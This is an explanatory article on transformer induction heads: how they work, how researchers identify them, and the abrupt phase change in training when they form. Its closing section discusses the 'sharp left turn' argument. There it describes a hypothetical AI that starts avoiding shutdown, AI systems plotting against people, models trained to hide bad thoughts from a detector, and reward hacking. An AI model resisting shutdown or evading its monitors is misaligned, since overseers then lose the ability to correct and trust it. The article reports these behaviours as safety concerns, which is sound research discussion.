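# Induction heads and sudden capability gains: does an abrupt change in training make earlier interpretability obsolete?

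## What is an induction head, and how does it work?

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in a text, looks at the word that came next, and makes the model more likely to produce that word again. Researchers care about induction heads largely because they form abruptly early in training, in the same short window in which the model gets much better at in-context learning. In-context learning means using information in the prompt to predict or perform better without any change to the model's weights. What researchers learn about a model before a sudden gain in ability might not hold afterwards, but in this case they could identify a mechanism that plausibly explains the gain. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, knew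 of no earlier mechanistic account of such an abrupt change in machine learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on what neural networks compute internally, lists the work on induction heads among the early studies of language models and uses it as a case study in three chapters.

### Transformer basics

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

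An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, with 768 numbers in a typical small model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, and at the end an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits. The stream does no processing itself and only carries information from earlier layers to later ones. It has far more dimensions than any one attention head uses (for example, 768 versus 64), so different heads can write into different subspaces without interfering with each other.

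A standard layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward network (the MLP), which works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLPs because they had made little progress in understanding them, and studied models of at most two layers. So the cleanest results about induction heads come from models simpler than any that people use.

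An attention head does two jobs that come apart neatly. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. The head first gives every position $j$ up to and including $i$ a score,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j ,$$

where $W_Q x_i$ is the query of the current position and $W_K x_j$ is the key of the position under consideration. A softmax over $j$ turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds the following vector to position $i$:

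$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the query-key circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to. The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ form the output-value circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions. To justify treating the circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record all the attention weights, and then run it again with those weights frozen. If we ignore the rescaling step called layer normalisation, the logits on the second run of a model without MLPs are a linear function of the tokens.

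### One sequence, step by step

The opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book repeats the phrase "The Dursleys" several times. The models studied by Olsson and colleagues split this phrase into four tokens. The last is "leys", and this example assumes the first three are "The", "D" and "urs". Suppose the phrase fills positions 1 to 4 of a text, and "The", "D" and "urs" appear again at positions 41 to 43. The model must then predict the token at position 44.

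The work starts in the first layer with a previous-token head. At every position this head attends one step back, and its output-value circuit writes the identity of the token it finds there into a subspace of its own:

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | D | "The" came just before |
| 3 | urs | "D" came just before |
| 4 | leys | "urs" came just before |
| … | … | … |
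| 43 (current) | urs | "D" came just before |

Position 4 therefore carries two facts after the first layer: its own token is "leys", and the token before it was "urs".

The induction head sits in the second layer. At position 43, it forms its query from the current token, "urs". Its keys come from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so each key encodes the token before its own position. The query therefore matches the key at position 4, and the head attends there, one position after the earlier "urs". Its output-value circuit then reads the token at position 4, "leys", and writes a vector that the unembedding turns into a higher logit for "leys".

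Of the two facts stored at position 4, only the fact that "urs" came before affects whether the head looks there, and only the word "leys" affects what it copies.

In the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for a token, the head at the final A attends to B and raises the logit of B. The head doesn't store a table of token pairs, so it works equally well on pairs that never occurred together in the training data. If the current token has not appeared earlier in the text, the head attends to a special token at the start and has almost no effect on the output.

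The same story in algebra takes one substitution. Let $e(t_j)$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and let $P$ be the matrix $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head. After the first layer, position $j$ holds roughly $e(t_j) + P\,e(t_{j-1})$. Put that into the induction head's score, leaving the query as the plain embedding of the current token:

$$s_{ij} \approx e(t_i)^T W_Q^T W_K\, e(t_j) \;+\; e(t_i)^T W_Q^T W_K P\, e(t_{j-1}) .$$

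The second term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If the matrix in the middle gives large values for identical tokens, the score peaks wherever $t_{j-1} = t_i$, which means right after each earlier occurrence of the current token.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) includes a proof that two layers with one head each, and no MLPs, are enough for an induction head. In the proof, one layer stores the pair (previous token, current token) using only relative position, and the other does the matching using only the content of tokens.

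### Why one layer is not enough

The score of position 4 has to depend on the token at position 3, which is impossible in a one-layer model. When the only attention layer reads the residual stream, position 4 holds "leys" and no information about the token before it. Whatever $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are, the score depends only on the tokens at positions 43 and 4, and possibly the distance between them. A head could attend to position 3 instead, since that position holds the same token as the current one, but it could then copy only "urs", which the model already has.

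One-layer models use context more crudely. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model, without MLPs, amounts to a table of two-word statistics plus "skip-trigrams", rules that raise the probability of C when the current token is B and A appeared somewhere earlier. Most of the heads use their capacity for copying. They attend back to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, based on the training data, and raise the probability of those same tokens. Some cases look a little like induction. For example, a name such as "Ralph" is often a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. At a bare "R", some heads attend back to the full " Ralph" and predict "alph".

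A single head splits each skip-trigram between its two circuits, so it cannot treat the three words jointly, and this causes odd errors. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". An induction head avoids these errors because it relies on how the token was used earlier in the current text rather than on which words usually go together.

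Theorists have since refined the claim about one layer, showing that it cannot do the task at any sensible size. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange when each holds part of an input, to show that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can do the task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of worked constructions, shows that a single layer cannot do the task if its size grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. Two layers can also handle a more general version of the task, in which a head matches on the last $k$ tokens instead of the current one alone. Earlier constructions with one head per layer needed three layers to cover every $k$, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces that to two.

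### Composition, and a test on the weights

Two attention heads compose when the later one reads the earlier one's output. The course notes *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) distinguish three types of composition by which of the later head's matrices reads that output: $W_Q$ in Q-composition, $W_K$ in K-composition, and $W_V$ in V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head looks, while V-composition changes what it moves. The circuit in the Dursley example uses K-composition, because the previous-token head's output feeds into the induction head's keys.

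Elhage and colleagues looked for composition by checking whether the relevant matrices overlap. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, they compute

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F},$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ measures the overall size of a matrix. They then subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. In the two-layer model they took apart, one head in the first layer stood out, and it composed with several heads in the second. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were the induction heads. The authors later found a bug in the code behind this measurement. The corrected version kept the link to the previous-token head but added something: two of the induction heads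 also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. They had separately checked V-composition by removing all of its contributions at once, and the loss hardly moved.

Overlap between matrices shows only that two heads are connected. Whether the connection performs matching, and whether the induction head really copies, takes another test, and here the authors turned to eigenvalues. Multiply out the path from an attended token to the logits:

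$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E ,$$

with $W_E$ the embedding and $W_U$ the unembedding. The result is a huge square matrix. Each entry gives the effect that attending to one token has on the logit of another, and the entries on the diagonal give the effect of each token on its own logit. If $Mv = \lambda v$ for a positive number $\lambda$, then the mix of tokens $v$ raises the logits of that same mix, which is copying in a broad sense. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. A convenient summary is therefore

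$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|},$$

which lies near 1 for a head that copies. The sum of the eigenvalues also equals the sum of the diagonal, so a positive value means that tokens raise their own logits on average. By this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

The same statistic also measures matching. In the second term of the score above, the matrix between the two tokens, written over the vocabulary, is $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K P\, W_E$. Positive eigenvalues mean the score goes up when the two tokens are the same. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads of the two-layer model by matching and copying, every induction head was in the extreme corner where both are strongly positive.

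They note that this test might be circular, because they chose these heads for their large K-composition. They answer that a large overlap can just as well have negative eigenvalues, so the sign is new information, which seems right. The test still doesn't prove copying, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and yet lower the logits of particular tokens when the head attends to them. It detects copying only on average.

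Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how complete the two-head account is in a replication that appears alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. Scherlis took two-layer models without MLPs, replaced the attention of individual heads with an idealised version, and compared the change in loss with the increase from removing the head entirely. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches and to the start token) recovered about 65%. Letting the rule also match on two tokens, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10%. These rules therefore leave roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a tiny model.

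Longer matches would help a head choose between possible successors. The Harry Potter passage contains both "Mrs Dursley" and "The Dursleys", so "urs" presumably precedes "ley" in some places and "leys" in others. A head that matches on "urs" alone cannot choose between them, but one that also uses the preceding words can favor "leys" after "The". Heads in larger models seem to choose between successors in different ways. *Not induction heads created equal* (2025) examines Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Some of its induction heads favor the most recent successor of the current token, others favor the first, and some use the tokens before the current one.

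### The definition by behaviour

Multiplying out weights gets much harder once a model has MLPs and many layers, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. On that sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, the statistics of English don't help a head that merely guesses which earlier words would fit after the current one.

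For a random block of $L$ tokens shown twice, the prefix-matching score of a head is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\; i-L+1} .$$

The token at position $i$ in the second copy also appeared at $i-L$ in the first copy, and the token that followed it there is at $i-L+1$. With $L = 25$, the sum includes the attention from position 30 to position 6. A score of 1 means that the head always puts all its attention on the right token. Olsson and colleagues use a start token followed by four copies of a block of 25 random tokens, excluding the most common and the rarest tokens, and average over ten such sequences. Their copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the head's direct effect on the logits favours the token it attends to over the other tokens in the sample. Neither score has a natural cut-off. Heads fall on a continuum, with a clear group well above chance.

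In small models without MLPs, the behavioural scores correlate well with the eigenvalue measures, so the two ways of identifying induction heads agree. We shouldn't assume they also agree in large models. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay that draws on six months of research at Redwood, argues that readers confuse the two definitions and wrongly conclude that someone has worked out the mechanism in large models. Nobody had when Olsson and colleagues wrote their paper, and they say they could not reverse-engineer the heads of large models. The essay mentions a clearer usage from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which "induction circuit" refers to the mechanism and "induction head" to any head that passes the behavioural test.

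A high score also doesn't show what else a head does. Induction is almost the only useful strategy on random tokens, so a head that does something more elaborate on ordinary text may fall back on it. The essay's example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Other researchers had traced the circuit it uses to decide which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object. Four heads in that circuit rank in the top 10% on both copying and prefix matching, but two of them feed an intermediate stage of the computation, while the other two take that stage's output and move the correct name into the answer. The test can also miss heads that use distant context. In a comment below the essay, its author describes swapping the distant context of single heads in GPT-2 small for unrelated text, which clearly hurt the model's predictions for some heads with low induction scores.

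### A second construction in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 also contains induction heads that use arithmetic on positions instead of K-composition with a previous-token head. In the Dursley example, the current "urs" is at position 43 and the earlier one is at position 3. An early head at position 43 attends to the earlier "urs" and retrieves its position, 3. The induction head builds its query from this number, shifts it forward by one, and attends to position 4. It then copies "leys", as in the K-composition circuit.

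Models often represent position with sines and cosines, which lets a matrix move a position forward by one. Each sine-cosine pair acts like a clock hand that turns by a fixed angle with each step, and this rotation is a linear operation that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can carry out. This is Q-composition, since the earlier head's output goes into the query. The circuit shifts the query forward by one place instead of shifting the keys back, as the usual circuit does.

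The construction is straightforward only if the residual stream carries positions. GPT-2 adds them to the stream at the start. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained use positions only in the queries and keys, so no head can copy a position from one token to another. Rotary attention, a popular way to encode position, has the same property. Searching GPT-2 only for pairs of a previous-token head and an induction head could therefore miss part of its mechanism for induction, although the behavioural test would still identify the induction heads themselves.

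### Fuzzy matching

The heads described so far match the current token to an earlier copy of the same token, then predict the token that followed it. Some heads in large models match more loosely, which Olsson and colleagues call "analogical sequence copying". These heads complete A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. If A and A\* are the same word in two languages, the rule amounts to a crude word-by-word translation.

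They illustrate this with three heads from a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. All three also went through the random-token tests:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The text given to the translation head repeats one sentence, about the largest temple the speaker has ever seen, in English, then French, then German. While processing a later version, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that matches the next word in meaning. On a plot, its attention follows a slightly irregular diagonal because the languages differ in word order and in how many tokens they need. Even when the head attends to the right place, it does not always directly raise the logit of the right word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.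 That may also explain its copying score of 0.20, which makes their statement that all three heads score highly on both tests seem overstated.

To study the pattern-matching head, the researchers made up a small classification task. Each line names a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, and ends in a colon and a number: 0 for month and animal, 1 for month and fruit, 2 for colour and animal, 3 for colour and fruit. Looking back at an earlier line of the same type helps the model predict the number. From the colons, the head puts about 65% of its attention on correct positions, compared with roughly a quarter if it spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels. It often gives little attention to similar lines of the wrong type. At a line with a month and "bird", for instance, it mostly attends to a line with another month and "fish" rather than one with a colour and "bird".

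We can only make an informed guess at how a single head does both literal and fuzzy copying. Exact copying is a special case of fuzzy copying, just as "translating" English into English repeats it. The score formula also allows fuzzy copying because it compares vectors, which deep in a large model are no longer plain token embeddings. If earlier layers have already placed an English word and its French equivalent close together in the residual stream, the same query-key comparison will match them. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the abstract heads also match on more than one preceding token, as the month-and-animal task seems to require, but they could not trace the weights to confirm either idea.

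Later work suggests that exact and fuzzy copying are partly separate. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes induction that copies single tokens from induction that works at the level of meaning. It compares the two to copying a sentence by hand, either letter by letter or a few familiar words at a time.

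## What happens during the phase change?

Olsson and colleagues studied the phase change by saving copies of language models during training and running the same measurements on every copy. They trained 34 transformers. Twelve were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had no MLPs. Another twelve had the same designs but were trained only on internet books. Six "full-scale" models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The last four were trained for an experiment with a modified architecture.

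The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, and the researchers saved 200 snapshots of each, roughly one every 50 million tokens. The full-scale models trained for much longer but have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, because the researchers mostly saved one each time the number of training steps doubled.

### A score for using context

A model usually predicts better the further it gets into a text, because it has more context to draw on. Olsson and colleagues turned this into a measure of in-context learning, the token-loss difference. If $\ell_k(n)$ is the average loss at the $k$-th token of a text after the model has trained on $n$ tokens, then

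$$\text{token-loss difference}(n) = \ell_{50}(n) - \ell_{500}(n) .$$

Their formal definition reverses the subtraction, which only flips the sign. They average the score over 10,000 512-token excerpts. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to establish the language and document type, so the score mostly reflects what the model gains from more specific context.

Losses are measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, a difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

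Early in training the score is below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it climbs to about 0.4 and stays there. For large models this window is perhaps 1–2% of training. In their technical details, Olsson and colleagues put the change earlier for the small models, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and say that over 75% of the final score forms in the window. A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 would account for only about 63%, so the score presumably starts well below 0.15.

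Models don't get gradually better at using context throughout training, and larger models don't end up with higher scores, though we might have expected both.

### What else changes in the same window

Induction heads form at the same time. The researchers measured each head's prefix-matching score in every snapshot. In models with at least two layers, some heads' scores rise sharply just as the token-loss difference rises. These heads are in the last layer of the small models without MLPs, while in the 24-layer and 40-layer models most of them are in the first half.

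The loss curve also has a bump. Loss normally falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, but during the phase change it falls faster again for a while. Olsson and colleagues call this the only part of training where the curve is not convex, although they report an unexplained loss spike in one six-layer model. The bump is small, but the curve averages over many thousands of tokens. A new skill that helps with only a few of them, such as arithmetic, would hardly move the curve, so a visible bump means that a great many predictions have changed. By contrast, in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), the overall loss falls smoothly while the model learns different grammatical patterns at different points in training.

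To follow the predictions in more detail, Olsson and colleagues took one token from each of the 10,000 excerpts and recorded every snapshot's loss on it. Each snapshot then becomes a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, and a training run becomes a path through that space. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most, to draw the paths of several models in two dimensions. The paths turn sharply during the phase change. The plot leaves out a lot, since the models also move in other directions.

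One-layer models form no induction heads, their token-loss difference stays low, their loss curve has no bump, and their path doesn't turn. Among the small models, the loss curves of deeper models first separate from the one-layer curve during the phase change.

Three of these four measures, the token-loss difference, the loss curve and the path, summarise the model's predictions on ordinary text. One large change in those predictions could move all three, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. The fourth, the prefix-matching score, comes from attention on random tokens. We therefore need to explain why a change inside the model coincides with a change in its predictions.

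### Which predictions change

Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the differences are at tokens that occur several times in the passage. The "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys" becomes much easier to predict, as we would expect from induction. The "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" becomes harder to predict. Both earlier uses of "Mrs" are followed by "Dursley", so the model now gives more probability to "D", the first token of "Dursley", and less to "Potter".

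The mistake is more informative than the success. Memorising more word pairs might also explain why the model predicts "leys" after "urs", but it would not explain why two earlier uses of "Mrs Dursley" make the model worse at predicting "Potter". A model that copies from its context would make this error. Still, this is a single passage, and the researchers present it only as an illustration.

### What the timing can and cannot show

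Two sharp changes are unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models, although the 34 models are not independent trials. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and models with the same dataset received the same examples in the same order, so something unusual in the data at that point could affect all of them. The small models trained only on books went through the change in the same way, which makes this explanation less likely.

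The training schedule could also be responsible for the phase change. The researchers reduced weight decay, which keeps the weights small, at about 5 billion tokens, too late to cause the change in the small models. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the small models' phase change. But the one-layer models followed the same schedule and had no phase change, so the schedule alone can't explain it.

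A common cause is harder to rule out. Models may first learn to combine layers during the phase change, which would let induction heads and many other circuits form together. Larger models have more heads and so more room for other circuits. A common cause would also explain the one-layer exception equally well. Olsson and colleagues therefore rate the co-occurrence as medium-strength, correlational evidence, and get their stronger evidence from ablations and altered architectures.

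### How abrupt is it?

The small models have about 40 snapshots between 1 and 3 billion tokens. That range covers a fifth of these short training runs and about 2,000 weight updates, although any single model may change over a shorter span. The change is "abrupt" compared with the rest of training, but it still takes many steps.

The full-scale models have far fewer snapshots. One comes at 2.15 billion tokens, just before the main window. In the four smaller models, the next two come at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one falls inside the window. In the two largest models, each step uses more tokens after the 2.15-billion snapshot, which makes the gap even wider. These snapshots can show that the score rose, but not much about the shape of the rise. As Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, a coincidence is also less surprising with only 15 points in time.

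Public models are often unsuitable for studying the phase change because their developers saved the first snapshot too late. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note that the earliest snapshot of OLMo, an open family of models, comes after 4 billion tokens, when the change is probably already over. They trained their own models of 50 to 350 million parameters and saved 30 snapshots over the first billion tokens, two thirds of them before 100 million. In their example model, the best prefix-matching score, the best head's effect on the logits and the rank of the correct token all change abruptly at about the same time. The change is more gradual when the model trains on shorter contexts or on text with fewer repeated word pairs, and no induction heads form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

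How sudden a change looks also depends on the scale of the training-token axis. The plots of the small models use a linear scale, while most plots of the full-scale models use a logarithmic one, which gives every doubling the same width. A logarithmic scale can make steady progress look sudden, because a score that grows by the same amount with every token makes half of its gain in the last doubling. On a linear scale, a change that finishes in the first 2% of a run looks like a vertical jump, even if it was levelling off smoothly from the start.

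The bump in the loss curve helps here. Suppose the loss $L$ keeps falling, and write $u = \ln n$ for the logarithm of the number of training tokens. Then

$$\frac{d^2L}{dn^2} = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(\frac{d^2L}{du^2} - \frac{dL}{du}\right).$$

A negative second derivative means the loss is falling faster and faster. Because $dL/du$ is negative, the left side can be negative only if $d^2L/du^2$ is also negative. So a speed-up on a linear axis always shows on a logarithmic one, but the reverse is not true. Exponential decay, for example, seems to speed up on a logarithmic axis even though it always slows down on a linear one. The small models, with their linear axis and dense snapshots, are therefore the better evidence that learning really accelerates.

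In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) raise a similar concern about other reports of sudden abilities, many of which rely on logarithmic plots. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Plotted on a linear axis, statistics such as average word length and the number of correct words show a transition from fragments to whole words, but the loss curve shows nothing unusual. This suggests that a transition can happen without being visible in the loss curve. The study tells us little about induction heads, though, because it covers one tiny model and a different kind of change.

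### Could the jump come from the metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score a model's output. Suppose a task requires five correct tokens in a row, and the chance of getting each right rises evenly from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%, which looks like a sudden gain. But the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

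Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using arithmetic problems and GPT-3 models of different sizes. The jumps became smooth curves when they counted errors instead of fully correct answers. With larger test sets, they found that even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. They also created jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough score. They don't rule out that some abilities do appear suddenly.

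I think the objection largely fails for the phase change. Schaeffer and colleagues treat per-token loss as improving smoothly even when a harsh score jumps, but the bump in the phase change is in the loss itself. The token-loss difference is one average per-token loss minus another, so it has no threshold and doesn't require the model to get several tokens right at once. Schaeffer and colleagues were also explaining jumps between models of different sizes, whereas the phase change happens while a single model trains.

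The prefix-matching score could jump while the query-key scores behind it grow steadily, because the softmax can turn a steady increase into a steep one. With 50 positions, a position whose query-key score is 2 above all the others gets about 13% of the attention. With a lead of 4 it gets 53%, and with a lead of 6 it gets 89%. But the softmax is part of the model rather than a choice about how to measure it, and what the head copies depends on the attention weights.

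Olsson and colleagues admit that their choice of tokens 50 and 500 is somewhat arbitrary. To check it, they looked at the loss at every position up to 512 throughout training, and at how fast it falls with the logarithm of the position. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops improving at around token 50, but afterwards it keeps improving well beyond that. Between tokens 50 and 500, each doubling of the context lowers the loss by an average of about 0.12 nats after the change, compared with less than 0.05 before. Other pairs of positions in this range should therefore also show the jump if they are far enough apart, but a pair within the first 50 tokens might miss much of it.

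A strict score can still affect when the change appears to happen. In the example from Aoyama and colleagues, accuracy on repeated random sequences rises slightly later than the other measures. Accuracy counts only the model's top choice, so it does not change when the correct token moves from last place, 50,257th, to second.

The dispute continues for other abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by training loss instead of size. On two sets of exam questions, accuracy stays at chance until the loss falls to about 2.2, and the probability of the correct answer has the same threshold. The Brier score, another continuous measure, is less clear because it also improves before the threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that several tasks, including modular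 arithmetic and some kinds of translation, still jump under continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed and finds that their results on addition form separate clusters even under a continuous score. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, the model's preference for grammatical sentences, measured continuously, mostly rises over the same interval as its accuracy. Harsh metrics probably explain only some sudden gains, a possibility that Schaeffer and colleagues had left open.

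### The same score at every size

After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, and it barely changes for the rest of training. This is odd because larger models predict better at every position. To check whether their choice of positions was hiding an effect of model size, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the last token of the full 8,192-token context with the loss at various earlier tokens. The difference still varied only slightly with size, and for some choices of earlier token it was slightly larger in the smaller models.

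The larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of the text, perhaps because they know more about the world and so need less context. After that, all the models improve by roughly the same amount. To use made-up numbers, a small model's loss might fall from 3.4 to 3.0 between tokens 50 and 500, and a large model's from 2.4 to 2.0.

Equal differences in loss don't necessarily mean equal skill. By token 50 the large model has already picked up most of the easy information, so its next 0.4 nats are probably harder to gain. The same applies to a single model late in training, since its loss at token 50 keeps falling. Nobody knows why the extra skill and the extra difficulty should cancel out so closely. Olsson and colleagues suggest that they may not have to cancel, because if context mostly supplies information that the model couldn't get in other ways, that information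 need not become harder to gain as the model improves elsewhere.

A constant score is weak evidence that the mechanism stays the same, because other circuits could take over some of the in-context learning after the phase change without changing the score. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence stronger that induction heads account for most in-context learning at the phase change than that they still do at the end of training.

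## Why might a sudden gain in ability make earlier interpretability obsolete?

Some AI safety researchers worry a great deal that a model could change quickly and that what people knew about it beforehand may no longer apply. The phase change is a small and harmless example of this. The best-known version of the worry concerns future systems far more capable than people. It comes from 2022 essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of such systems.

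### The sharp left turn

*AGI Ruin*, an essay by MIRI's Yudkowsky, lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. Item 15 is that fast gains in capability seem likely and may break many "alignment-required invariants" at once. These invariants are properties that must stay true for the system to remain safe, such as letting its operators switch it off.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, and for a long time their behaviour did this well enough. By Yudkowsky's rough dating, this was still true when farming began, 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans. Then a great deal of technology, including contraception, arrived in one burst, and many assumptions that had held in the ancestral environment failed together.

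Multiple safeguards give less protection when they tend to fail together. Suppose developers rely on three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail 0.1% of the time. But if each safeguard fails exactly when one shared assumption about how the system works is false, all three fail together 10% of the time.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares describes a "sharp left turn", the point at which a system's skills start to carry over to domains far from its training but its alignment (roughly, its tendency to do what its developers intended) does not. Soares argues that training on many different tasks rewards the same habits of accurate thinking, which pushes a system towards general competence, while nothing comparable pushes it towards one particular set of goals. In Soares's example, a fictional company trains its systems in video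 games, finds that they follow instructions and accept shutdown, and decides that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes generally capable and starts to avoid shutdown, because being switched off would interfere with almost any goal it might have.

Neither essay is mainly about interpretability. Soares makes the connection in a follow-up post, which criticises various research plans through dialogues with mostly imaginary versions of the researchers. One plan is to train a second system that reports what the main system knows. Soares compares this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientists decode the visual cortex and keep up well until the primates invent language and abstract mathematics. Tools that could read what an animal sees are then little use for reading its thoughts about topology. Soares adds that a reporting system that did keep up would itself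 have to be very capable, and the researchers would then have to make sure that it stayed honest.

### The argument in steps

Neither writer sets out the case against earlier interpretability as a list of premises, but it goes roughly like this:

1. At some point, an AI system's abilities will improve sharply across many domains.
2. The new abilities will depend on new internal computations, such as new concepts or new ways of learning.
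3. Researchers will have developed and tested their findings and tools on the earlier system, and these will fail where the computations have changed.
4. Researchers will not have time to replace them before the new system becomes dangerous.

Therefore, earlier interpretability will fail when people most need it.

The brain-scanning example supports a weaker conclusion. When the primates start to do topology, everything the scientists learned about the visual cortex is still true, but it doesn't cover the thoughts they now care about. "Obsolete" can thus mean either that a finding is no longer true or that it no longer explains enough, and the sharp left turn argument needs only the second meaning. Barez and colleagues raise a similar worry in their 2026 survey, where they describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn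 that the gap may widen as models grow, and it could do so even if every old finding stayed true.

Speed matters mainly for the last premise. If the same change took five years instead of five weeks, the old tools could still fail, but researchers might have time to build new ones.

Much of Yudkowsky's pessimism doesn't depend on interpretability becoming obsolete. The MIRI essay also argues that a working tool might reveal that a moderately capable system is plotting against people, but leave developers not knowing how to build a stronger system that doesn't plot. If developers train a system against a detector of bad thoughts, they also partly train it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. So even if findings about induction heads remained valid, that would address only some of his reasons for pessimism.

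### Reasons to expect understanding to last

The most direct reply to the third premise is the universality hypothesis. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on the circuits inside neural networks, defines this as the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. If that is right, a new model consists largely of familiar parts, and work on earlier models helps researchers understand it.

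Olsson and colleagues quote a comparison between interpretability and anatomy from the same line of research. If every animal species had an unrelated anatomy, biologists would rarely study any beyond humans and a few domestic animals. Similarly, if universality is mostly false, interpretability researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

Universality can hold at different levels. Two models may have heads with the same attention pattern, and they may also build those heads from the same circuit. Olsson and colleagues make the stronger claim for induction heads, although GPT-2's position-based construction suggests that different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Universality makes earlier findings less likely to become false, but even perfect universality would not ensure that they are enough to understand a stronger model. That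 model could contain every circuit found in a weaker one, plus a new circuit that produces the dangerous behaviour.

Researchers can also respond by studying sudden changes themselves. Olsson and colleagues point out that abrupt changes make it harder to prepare for problems such as reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. They hope that looking at one phase change "up close" will give lessons that apply to others. The induction case is attractive because the change is visible both in the loss curve and in identifiable circuits. They compare this to statistical physics, which explains temperature and pressure through the behaviour of particles. They call their work only a very preliminary step towards confidence in a model's safety.

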